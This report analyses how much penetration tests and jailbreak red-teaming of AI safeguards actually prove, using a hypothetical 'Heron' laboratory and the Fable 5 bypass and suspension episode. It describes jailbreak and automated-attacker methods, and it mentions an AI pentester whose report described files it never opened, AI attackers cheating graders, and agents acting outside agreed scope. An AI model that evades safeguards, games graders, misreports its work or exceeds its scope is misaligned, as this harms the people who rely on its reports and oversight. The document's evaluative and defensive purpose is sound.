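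During planning, the company and the testers write down the rules of engagement: which systems the testers may attack, which techniques they may use, at what hours, and when they must stop. Management approves the plan, and nobody attacks anything yet. In the discovery phase, the testers collect machine names, software versions and staff contact details. They compare what they find with databases of known flaws and their own experience.

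Then they attack. One flaw seldom gives them full access, but it often lets them see more of the network, so they return to discovery from their new position and attack again. In most tests, they look for combinations of flaws that they can exploit in this way. At the Heron laboratory, they might combine three weaknesses that would not look alarming alone, by finding an engineer's password on a neglected web server, using it to open an internal tool, and using that tool to issue access keys.

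The testers keep logs throughout, and their final report describes the flaws, rates the risk and recommends repairs. After the repairs they should try the same attacks again. Oddly, a report with eleven flaws and a successful retest can be more reassuring than a report with none, because it proves that these testers can find flaws in this kind of system. (It also proves that the system had eleven flaws, and there may be a twelfth.)

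The company also has to decide where the testers start and who knows about them. In an external test, they start from the internet with almost no information. In an internal test, they start inside the network with the access of an ordinary employee or an administrator. If the same people do both, NIST recommends doing the external test first so that they don't bring inside knowledge to it.

In a covert test, senior managers know about the test but the IT staff do not, so it shows whether anybody notices an intruder. That matters for a company like Anthropic, whose plan for jailbreaks relies on catching attackers early. But NIST warns that covert testers don't try every control and normally exploit only the most basic flaws, so passing a covert test is little evidence that a system has no subtler ones.

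NIST says one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk of damaging live systems. The Heron claim lasts six months, so with yearly tests, every second claim would rely on a test of an older system.

### What there is to attack

The obvious targets are the laboratory's login pages, the internal tools staff use to approve customers or switch off safeguards, and every machine that stores or runs the weights. Access also depends on people and systems outside the laboratory. Customers' programs identify themselves with API keys, secret strings that work much like passwords, and copies of these keys are stored on computers the laboratory has never seen. Contractors at approved organisations may also have access. Some customers may reach the model through a cloud company that resells it and has its own accounts and administrators.

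*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper supported by Google, lists the dangers of giving outsiders access to a model. It is about organisations that evaluate models for AI companies, but several of the dangers apply equally to customers. Access may stay active after an outsider's authorisation has ended, or someone may steal the outsider's credentials. In 2025, for example, thieves stole the tokens that connected a chatbot called Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, took large volumes of data, and searched it for more passwords and keys.

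A third danger is accidental exposure, as happened with Meta's restricted language model LLaMA. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even a perfect penetration test of Meta's own servers would have missed this route, because Meta had already sent the files to other people's computers.

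A laboratory can't add those computers to the test without their owners' consent. It can authorise attacks on its own systems, but having a bank as a customer doesn't give it the right to authorise attacks on the bank's network. NIST tells testers to check before they start that every public address on their list belongs to the organisation that hired them. Unless each of Heron's 60 approved organisations consents, the test will stop at the laboratory's boundary. But the Heron claim includes attackers who have help from an employee at one of those organisations.

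Perhaps five of the 60 organisations would agree to be tested. NIST allows testers to sample, and says that scanning a few machines can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands if the machines have similar configurations. That reasoning doesn't apply to 60 organisations with different staff, suppliers and habits, and the ones that volunteer are probably better defended than the rest.

### Coverage has several dimensions

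Suppose the Heron laboratory lists 40 of its own systems and hires three experienced testers, who attack 38 of them and fail to break into any. The laboratory can truthfully report that it tested 95% of its systems. But a criminal group could still get in through a contractor of an approved organisation, whose systems were not on the list, much as outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026.

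| Dimension | What the clean test covered | What the criminals use |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 38 of the laboratory's 40 listed systems | A contractor's laptop, which is on nobody's list |
| Starting access | A public account, and a staff account at the laboratory | A working key from a bribed employee |
| Attacker skill | Three experienced testers | One competent person |
| Techniques | Software flaws and weak passwords | Deceiving a colleague into approving a new device |
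| Time | Ten working days | Three months, mostly spent waiting |

The testers were more skilled than the criminals needed to be, and it made no difference.

A coverage percentage for one dimension of a penetration test hides gaps in the others. Suppose there are 40 systems, three possible starting points (a public account, a laboratory employee's account and an approved organisation's account) and four families of technique (software flaws, bad credentials, deception and physical entry), which makes 480 combinations. If testers cover 38 systems from two starting points with two families of technique, they have covered 95% of the systems but only 152 combinations, or 32%. The lower figure reflects more of the gaps, but it isn't a good measure of security either, because some combinations make little sense and a few are very important. Both figures also omit the contractor's laptop, which isn't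 among the 40 systems.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe an upper limit on the share of a system's exploitable flaws that a company's tests can find. They sort the flaws by the kind of test that can discover them and call each kind's share ν. A company that runs only some kinds of test can find at most the sum of their shares, however good its tools are. If 40% of Heron's exploitable flaws lie in how approved organisations handle keys, a test confined to the laboratory can find at most 60%. Flaws that arise only when an attacker links two weaknesses have their own share, so a company that runs several separate scanners will miss them.

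Penetration tests have time limits, so they can miss access that outlives its authorisation. In ten days, testers can't learn whether a key issued today will still work three months after its owner leaves, unless somebody gives them an old key to try. A clerk could find the problem in an afternoon by comparing the list of active keys with the list of current staff. NIST likewise says that examination (reading documents, settings and logs) is more likely than testing to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration.

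### How much testers miss

Testers miss many flaws even within the agreed scope. In a 2011 study by Austin and Williams, one tester spent 15 hours improvising attacks on Tolven, a medical records program, and found no flaws. The researchers found almost one flaw an hour in the same program when they followed a written test plan.

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated that comparison on OpenMRS, a larger medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two forms of manual penetration testing and two automated techniques. The improvised attacks came from 62 students.

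| Technique | All flaws found | More severe flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised attacks by people | 185 | 165 |
| A written plan of 131 tests, run by people | 37 | 32 |
| Automated attacks on the running program | 23 | 17 |
| Automated scans of the source code | 823 | 142 |
| Total without duplicates | 1,033 | 329 |

The techniques found mostly different flaws. The three that attack a running program found 211 flaws between them, and the source code scans found only one of these. Without the scans, the researchers would have missed about 43% of the more severe flaws. The 62 students found half of the more severe flaws that anybody found. Others may remain undiscovered, so the students found at most half of all the more severe flaws.

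OpenMRS is one program and the testers were students, so the percentages won't carry over to a professional team at an AI company. The lack of overlap is harder to dismiss. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner ran an automated penetration tool on nine versions of the same web application and reviewed the source code by hand. A Berkeley dissertation that includes this work, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, concludes that the two techniques complement each other.

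The dissertation also describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 reviewers to search the source code of one small web application for security flaws. Their results varied widely and were poor overall, and none found all seven known flaws. Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well.

A laboratory that vouches for its penetration test by listing the testers' qualifications is relying on something that failed to predict results when someone measured it. That measurement involved reading code, which is a different job from breaking into a network, and the very best attackers may be an exception. Even so, hiring a second team that works separately is probably more useful than hiring a more qualified team.

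### Planting flaws to measure the find rate

In all these studies, the researchers could count only the flaws that somebody found. If researchers plant flaws themselves, they can also count how many of those everybody missed.

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, built a working photo-sharing site with 16 flaws of common types and ran 11 automated scanners on it. The best scanners found six. All 11 missed the same eight flaws, even after the researchers directed each scanner to the vulnerable pages by hand. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16.

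Price was a poor guide to quality. A scanner that cost about $190 got the same final ranking score as one that cost between $6,000 and $30,000. Many failures had mundane causes. Several flaws lay behind steps that the scanners couldn't complete, such as uploading a picture, and finding one required some understanding of what a discount coupon is for. One scanner guessed the administrator's password and logged in but reported nothing, apparently because it didn't detect that the login had worked.

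The scanners of 2010 are obsolete, but the design is still good, and it provides the positive control needed to interpret a test that finds no flaws. The Heron laboratory could plant 20 flaws in a copy of its systems, ten in its own servers and ten in the process for issuing and withdrawing approved organisations' keys. Suppose the testers, who don't know about the plan, find nine of the ten in the servers and one of the ten in the key process. Their overall find rate is 50%, which isn't accurate for either part.

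Suppose the same testers then examine the real systems and find nothing. Somebody who had given each part a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw should lower that to about 9% for the servers, but only to 47% for the key process.

Planted flaws can only imitate flaws that people already know about. Testers who suspect that flaws have been planted may also search longer than usual, and the copy they test may differ from the live system in a setting that matters. Planting real flaws in the live system would be reckless, but the laboratory could safely put a dummy file where the weights would be and see whether any tester retrieves it.

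### Tests built around a particular attacker

Financial regulators have developed threat-led penetration tests under schemes such as the Bank of England's CBEST and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU. These tests start from intelligence about who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, whereas an ordinary penetration test starts from a list of systems. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems while only a few people at the bank know about the exercise.

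This kind of testing suits a containment claim fairly well, because the claim already includes a description of the attackers. For Heron, the testers would play a criminal group with ten members and $1 million. They would have months instead of days, and would choose their own targets. One team would start with a public account, and another with the laptop and login of an engineer at an approved organisation that had agreed to take part. Giving testers the engineer's access means they don't have to bribe anybody, and it tests what happens after a bribe has worked, which is the part the laboratory can do something about.

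Threat-led tests are narrow. A team that finds one good route has no reason to examine the other 39 systems, and if it imitates last year's criminals, it may neglect what next year's will try. NIST says that covert tests as a class examine the damage an adversary could do and don't focus on identifying vulnerabilities. A laboratory therefore also needs ordinary tests, so that it can fix the flaws a more original criminal would use. But if it can afford only one test as evidence for its claim, it should choose the threat-led one, because ten days of scanning the laboratory's servers would leave half of the Heron claim's starting points untested.

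### When the tester is a program

AI systems can now do much of this work, which makes tests cheaper and changes how to interpret a test that finds no way in. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, partly modelled on real break-ins, to test Incalmo, a system in which a language model plans the broad steps of an attack and specialised programs carry them out. Incalmo captured at least one valuable machine or set of data on 37 of the networks. The best earlier system, which let a language model issue commands directly, did so on three.

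Both systems used Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Incalmo also succeeded with smaller models on most of the networks, so the software around the model mattered more than the model's size.

A company that had used only the earlier system would have received 37 clean reports. Incalmo broke into 34 of those 37 networks. Someone who began by thinking a network equally likely to be breakable or sound should, after a clean result from the earlier system, still put the chance that it is breakable at 48%. After a clean result from Incalmo, that falls to 7%. (This assumes that the network resembles the 40 in the benchmark and that the system gets several attempts. Singer and colleagues measured the reliability of single attempts separately.)

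Incalmo looked only for publicly known flaws, so its results would be weak evidence about an attacker who discovers new ones. But its successful attacks took less than an hour and cost at most $15 each. At that price, the criminals in the Heron claim could pay for more than 60,000 attempts. Most of these would repeat each other, but a laboratory that tests once a year has little basis for calling such persistent attackers unrealistic.

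Sonnet 4 is also an old model now. If attackers' tools improve as fast as OpenAI's exploit-writing models have, a penetration test that finds no flaws at the start of Heron's six months will be out of date well before they end.

Testers therefore need the strongest tools that attackers could plausibly have, but a model's safeguards can prevent its use in tests. Singer and colleagues couldn't try OpenAI's GPT‑5 models because the public service refused to carry out attacks. Outside testers with ordinary accounts may run into the same obstacle, while criminals can use models without safeguards. The Heron laboratory can easily avoid this problem by giving its testers the unblocked version of Heron. It should want to be the first to learn whether Heron can break into the systems that guard it.

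AI testers also make errors that readers of their reports may not notice. Noumi and colleagues built an AI penetration tester, and one of its reports confidently described files that the tester had never opened. The cause was the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. A model with room for 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) that uses 12,000 for standing instructions and about 28,000 more for each phase of the test begins to lose its earliest evidence during the seventh phase. To prevent this, Noumi and colleagues gave each phase to a separate agent that passes on only a short summary. A client should still check the logs before believing that an AI tester examined everything on its list.

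Scoring can also go wrong, because some testing software records "attack failed" whenever it can't determine the outcome. Noumi and colleagues show that this biases every later figure, and that the bias comes from the most evasive and most severe responses. The scanner that logged in as administrator without detecting it made a similar error 16 years earlier. Attempts that can't be scored need their own category, and a person should review them.

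Finally, an AI tester has to obey the rules of engagement. Noumi and colleagues argue that written instructions to the model can't guarantee this, so a separate program must block any action outside the agreed scope. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason to follow this advice.

### What a company would have to publish

"An independent firm tested our systems and found no critical issues" is compatible with a two-day scan of the login page. It is also compatible with six months of determined attack by people who would almost certainly have found a way in. A reader can't weigh such a sentence at all. The Heron laboratory could instead publish something like this:

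> Two outside teams of five people each spent three months separately attacking Heron's systems, ending two weeks before release. Both used Heron without its safeguards. One team began with a public account, and the other with the laptop and login of an engineer at an approved organisation. We prohibited physical entry and threats. Three of our 60 approved organisations allowed attacks on their networks, but our cloud reseller did not. In an earlier trial, the teams found nine of ten flaws planted in our servers and one of ten planted in our process for managing keys. In the main test, they found eleven real flaws, and our repairs stopped ten of the attacks on retest. Neither team obtained an exploit or the weights. When time ran out, one team was still pursuing a lead through the reseller.

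This is much less comfortable to read, because the approved organisations learn from it that the key process has barely been tested, that one known flaw is still open, and that somebody should finish following the lead through the reseller. The laboratory may reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the nature of the open flaw, and show them to a regulator or an outside auditor instead. That reason doesn't justify hiding how long the teams worked or where they started.

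The laboratory should also announce each test before it begins and commit to publishing the outcome. Suppose its systems contain one serious flaw that each test has a 50% chance of finding. If the laboratory quietly orders five independent tests without fixing the flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one will miss it, and the laboratory could publish only that report.

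## Red-team tests of the safeguards on a public version

An attacker who can't break into the laboratory can still open an ordinary account. With models like Heron and Fable 5, only the safeguards then keep the attacker from using the restricted abilities. Companies test these safeguards by having red teams attack them, often with the same access as a paying customer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two stages of screening for cyber misuse. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests. To succeed, a red team has to get past all of these safeguards and obtain something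 an attacker could use.

### What a test measures

Red teams mostly report how many hours they needed to find a jailbreak. Hours are easy to count, but they depend on the testers' experience and on whether the company bans their accounts. Someone who broke last month's version starts with plenty of ideas, while a newcomer may spend the same hours learning what the classifiers block. Testers also work more slowly if the company bans their accounts after ten blocked requests. If nobody finds a jailbreak, the hours spent are only a minimum for how long that team would need.

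A jailbreak's breadth matters as much as the effort needed to find it, and Anthropic has described the broadest kind, a universal jailbreak, in three ways. At launch, it was one that let users interact with Fable 5 as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, describes it as "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes it as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A jailbreak that unlocked half of all attack tasks would meet the 12 June description and perhaps neither of the others. A laboratory that wants to report "no universal jailbreak" should therefore list the tasks beforehand and state how many a jailbreak has to unlock to count as universal.

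The answers may also be poor. A model that a user has tricked into answering can be vague or wrong, or the answer may come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The useful comparison is between the jailbroken model, the unrestricted model and the fallback on the same tasks. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to build working exploits for flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 succeeded in 30%. It would have recovered

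(30 − 8.8)/(88.4 − 8.8)

or about 27% of the ability that the safeguards withhold.

That calculation works only on tasks where the two models differ clearly in performance. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A red team that tried 50 of those tasks would expect about 42 successes from a complete jailbreak and 39 from the fallback, too small a difference to tell which had occurred. The same problem arises in the Fable 5 episode.

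Companies also publish a figure that looks like a jailbreak result and isn't one. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, after an average of 27 turns. The runs used the benchmark's ordinary instructions. They show that the classifiers recognise this kind of work when nobody is hiding it, which they need to do, but a criminal would hide it. (The average of 27 turns also raises the question of how much useful work the model did before the block. The three runs without a flag deserve a look for the same reason.)

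### When the judge is wrong

A person or program has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. An expert can read every attempt when there are only a few. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful aims and generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. With that many, a judge that mistook one in a thousand failed attempts for a success would add hundreds of false successes.

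Suppose the Heron laboratory runs 10,000 automated attempts, of which 20 produce dangerous help. Its judge correctly labels 80% of the successes but also labels 1% of the failures as successes. The laboratory would then count 16 real successes and about 100 false ones, and estimate a success rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 0.2%.

Now the engineers repair the safeguards so well that no attack succeeds. The judge still labels about 100 attempts as successes, all of them false. The engineers see the count fall only from 116 to 100, conclude that the repair hardly worked, and may even remove it. The judge also missed four real successes before the repair, and one of them could have been a universal jailbreak. If the laboratory knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the average success rate, but it still can't tell which successful attacks the judge missed.

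Red-team tests can give the attacker a goal that a program can check, which is much better than asking another model whether the answer looks dangerous. In an internal Anthropic test called rewind-attacker, an AI attacker without safeguards of its own tries to make the protected model complete a cyberattack task in a sealed environment. The attacker can call the model up to 400 times, learns when the system has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attack reached its goal. This method still requires some judgement, because an AI attacker can sometimes pass the check without completing the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a separate grader that looks for such cheating.

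People who read the same transcripts can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of permitted answers. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. Six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

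So the number of breaks is 11, four or zero, depending on who counts and what they count. Anthropic counts zero because Fable 5.1 never produced a complete exploit alone, which is fair if the question is only about Fable 5.1. But the Heron claim covers whether criminals obtain an exploit, and they can use two models as easily as the testers did, so the Heron laboratory would have to examine the four cases much more closely. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided. It could check this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's help. The four cases would be harmless if the weaker model succeeded, while a failure would show that Fable 5.1's help had mattered.

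### From ten minutes to thousands of hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the effort needed to break several generations of safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released about six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and about 7 hours in the later one. That is roughly 40 times as long but still only about one working day, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

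*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Anthropic's account of testing its new classifiers in January 2026. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. A month later, AISI reported a stronger automated attack, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find again.

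| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier of two models | about 10 minutes | Found |
| AISI, later of two models | about 7 hours | Found |
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | over 1,700 hours | None found |
| AISI on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | within 6 hours | Found |
| All testers on Fable 5, by 12 June 2026 | thousands of hours | None found |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1, September 2026 | about 74 hours | None found |

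AISI's 7 hours are the time one expert team needed to break a set of safeguards, while the 1,700 hours spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers are a total across all participants. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that the classifiers are 240 times as strong. If a hundred people each spent 17 hours, many of them probably spent most of that time on the same early ideas. The attempts also averaged one every 31 seconds, which is hardly enough time for an expert to think about the last answer. As with the campaigns discussed earlier, the number of separate, serious efforts would be more informative than the total number of hours or attempts.

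Still, the difference is too large to dismiss. If ordinary testers could find a universal jailbreak in a day, someone would probably have found one in those 1,700 hours. The result is decent evidence that the safeguards are not easy to break. It is weaker evidence that they would stop AISI's best people, who may be much better than the average tester, or anyone who has the February attack.

AISI's own result on Fable 5 is harder to place in the table. CNAS writes, citing Anthropic's system card, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic named AISI among the testers and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal. But a reader told only that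 there was "no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" would not learn that the most skilled testers had made progress within a day and continued to make more.

Other contractors found less in Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers can help defenders as well as attackers. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

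These tests involved much less effort than the attack that a claim like Heron's describes. Ten criminals working full time for six months would put in about 10,000 hours, and Trajectory Labs spent less than 1% of that.

Since then, Anthropic has replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the new version blocked about 55% fewer requests in early use, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if nearly all the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. However, Anthropic has also argued that blocking some harmless requests helps to contain jailbreaks, so fewer blocks could mean less protection. Running the same attackers against both versions and publishing both results would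 settle the question, but Pogorelec gives no percentage for the attacks.

On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the set consists of jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew, it favours GPT-6 Astra, because its developers could train against them. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers, which is a better test of how the model would handle future attacks. Neither result carries over to GPT-6.2 Astra unless somebody repeats the tests on it. AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards is well suited to repeated testing, because OpenAI set it up in 2025 as a continuing collaboration instead of tying it to one launch.

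### Why attack success rates don't compare

SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. These figures do not show that Fable 5 is safer than Astra.

Anthropic's attacker had hundreds of turns in which to reach a goal, and could go back when the system blocked it. OpenAI counted refusals of requests. The number of tries alone can greatly change the reported success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker with 400 tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could therefore correctly report a success rate of 1% per try or 98% per attacker for the same safeguards.

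Anthropic described its test tasks as mostly simple and unlike real cyberattacks, and said that nobody had yet succeeded on more complex, realistic ones. The 5.4% is therefore probably too high as an estimate for serious attacks. It could also be too low, because Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks from internal automated red teams. If the attacker in the test resembles those red teams, the safeguards are likely to block it more often than they would block an unfamiliar attacker.

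Even Anthropic's own figures for successive models can't always be compared directly. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, replaced the grader that detects cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. It then retested Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 under the new rules, and Fable 5.1 proved about as robust as Fable 5. Comparing the new result with the old 5.4% would not have shown whether any difference came from the safeguards or from the test.

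An outsider can do the same for several companies' models at once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Money is a good unit because it covers both the attacker's time and the price of the attempts. For the two models that withstood the test, the result is again only a minimum price, to be compared with the $1 million that the criminals in the Heron claim have.

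The comparison also requires a common definition of harm, but companies change their definitions. Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of the work of finding software flaws. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the person looking is more likely to be an attacker. A prompt that got Fable 5 to find a flaw counted as a jailbreak in June, but by September the same answer could be allowed. The number of jailbreaks can therefore fall without the classifiers improving at stopping them.

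### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. A public bounty had produced no universal jailbreak.

Within days, Amazon researchers reported a bypass of the safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS writes that reports about Amazon and several other companies reached US officials, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No government had used these powers against an AI model before. Anthropic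 couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government regarded this as a national security matter. Officials described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", and so gave the finding more weight than an anonymous claim. They published little of their reasoning, but there is a serious argument for the order. Fable 5 had abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public two months earlier, and a capable company had got past the safeguards within days of release. Nobody could know on 12 June whether the technique would stay narrow, and AISI had already shown with its own jailbreak that a few days' work can turn a limited one into a more capable one. If the bypass proved broad, each day of public access would have given criminals more time to exploit it, and a later fix could not undo any harm already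 done.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the flaws it saw in a demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

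Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

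On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Paubox, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked closely to "analyze and approve Fable 5". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* says the settlement also included an offer of expanded early access for the government. Fable 5's return is therefore poor evidence of what officials thought of the classifier alone.

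### What Amazon's report was evidence of

Much of the dispute came from confusing the claim that a search had found no universal jailbreak with the claim that no bypass exists. No search, however long, could establish the second claim, and Anthropic had never made it. Amazon's report refuted that claim but was compatible with the first.

Since Anthropic expected narrow bypasses even if its safeguards worked as designed, finding one was about as likely with good safeguards as with bad ones. The likelihood ratio was therefore near 1, and the report alone should barely have changed anyone's estimate of how hard a universal jailbreak would be. The thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak were still better evidence on that question, but they were little help to an official who wanted to know what this particular technique could do.

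The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, criminals don't need a jailbroken Fable 5 to get it. But a task that every model can do can't show whether the technique would also have unlocked abilities that only Mythos has. Testing that would require using the technique on tasks that Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency handle future reports by reproducing the attack, trying variants and testing it on other companies' models. They could also try harder tasks with little extra work.

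Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case within its "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak has to get past those blocks before it reaches anything dangerous. Most of what Amazon found fits that description. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because writing exploits is on Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block. It is fair to say that the safeguards failed at something they were supposed to do, apparently without causing harm. Both the government's concern about the failure and Anthropic's insistence on how little it revealed were therefore reasonable.

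The same report would not have refuted Heron's claim, which concerns exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it saw as previously known. If the Heron laboratory had claimed only that its safeguards were "strong", it and the government could have argued indefinitely about whether the report refuted that claim.

The figure of over 99% also covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, on which Anthropic trained the new classifier. An attacker who reads about the repair will change the technique, and the figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks changed versions. Even the original technique might get through if someone repeated it often enough. Anthropic adds that the model's answers in the few remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is right, the rate hardly matters, but then the evidence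 for the repair depends mostly on somebody's judgement of those answers.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate how serious the bypass was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

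A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks or targets on which it works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

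The scorer adds the four ratings to get a provisional level. The final level may be higher, for instance if no fix is expected soon or if one answer revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but it may not be lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but one that produces the same answer today gets CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw. Amazon's bypass would presumably get CJS-0 too if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do everything the bypass had shown.

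Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already get is reasonable for a single jailbreak at a given time, but works less well for judging a restriction over time. Once several companies sell models as capable as Mythos, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can get from the others, so each jailbreak scores lower even though the total danger may be greater than ever. Each company could then point to its rivals' weak safeguards as a reason not to worry about its own. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of two major models for under $300 each, which suggests how low the common baseline can be.

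A more basic objection is that a developer scoring its own failures has a reason to score them low, since a high score could lead to bad publicity or another order to switch the model off. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but only after the scorer has chosen the four ratings. The scorer also decides which weaker models to compare, on which tasks, and whether an answer counts as useful to an expert. Even honest scoring could be biased, because Anthropic's staff know what the safeguards were designed to do and may see a permitted answer where a tester sees a break, as happened with the 11 candidates from Trajectory Labs.

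A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed a different set of axes for the government to use. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth is a useful addition because Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for the kind of progress AISI made against Fable 5. But moving the scoring to the government wouldn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because in June, officials who had just taken a widely used product offline would have had reasons to prefer a high score.

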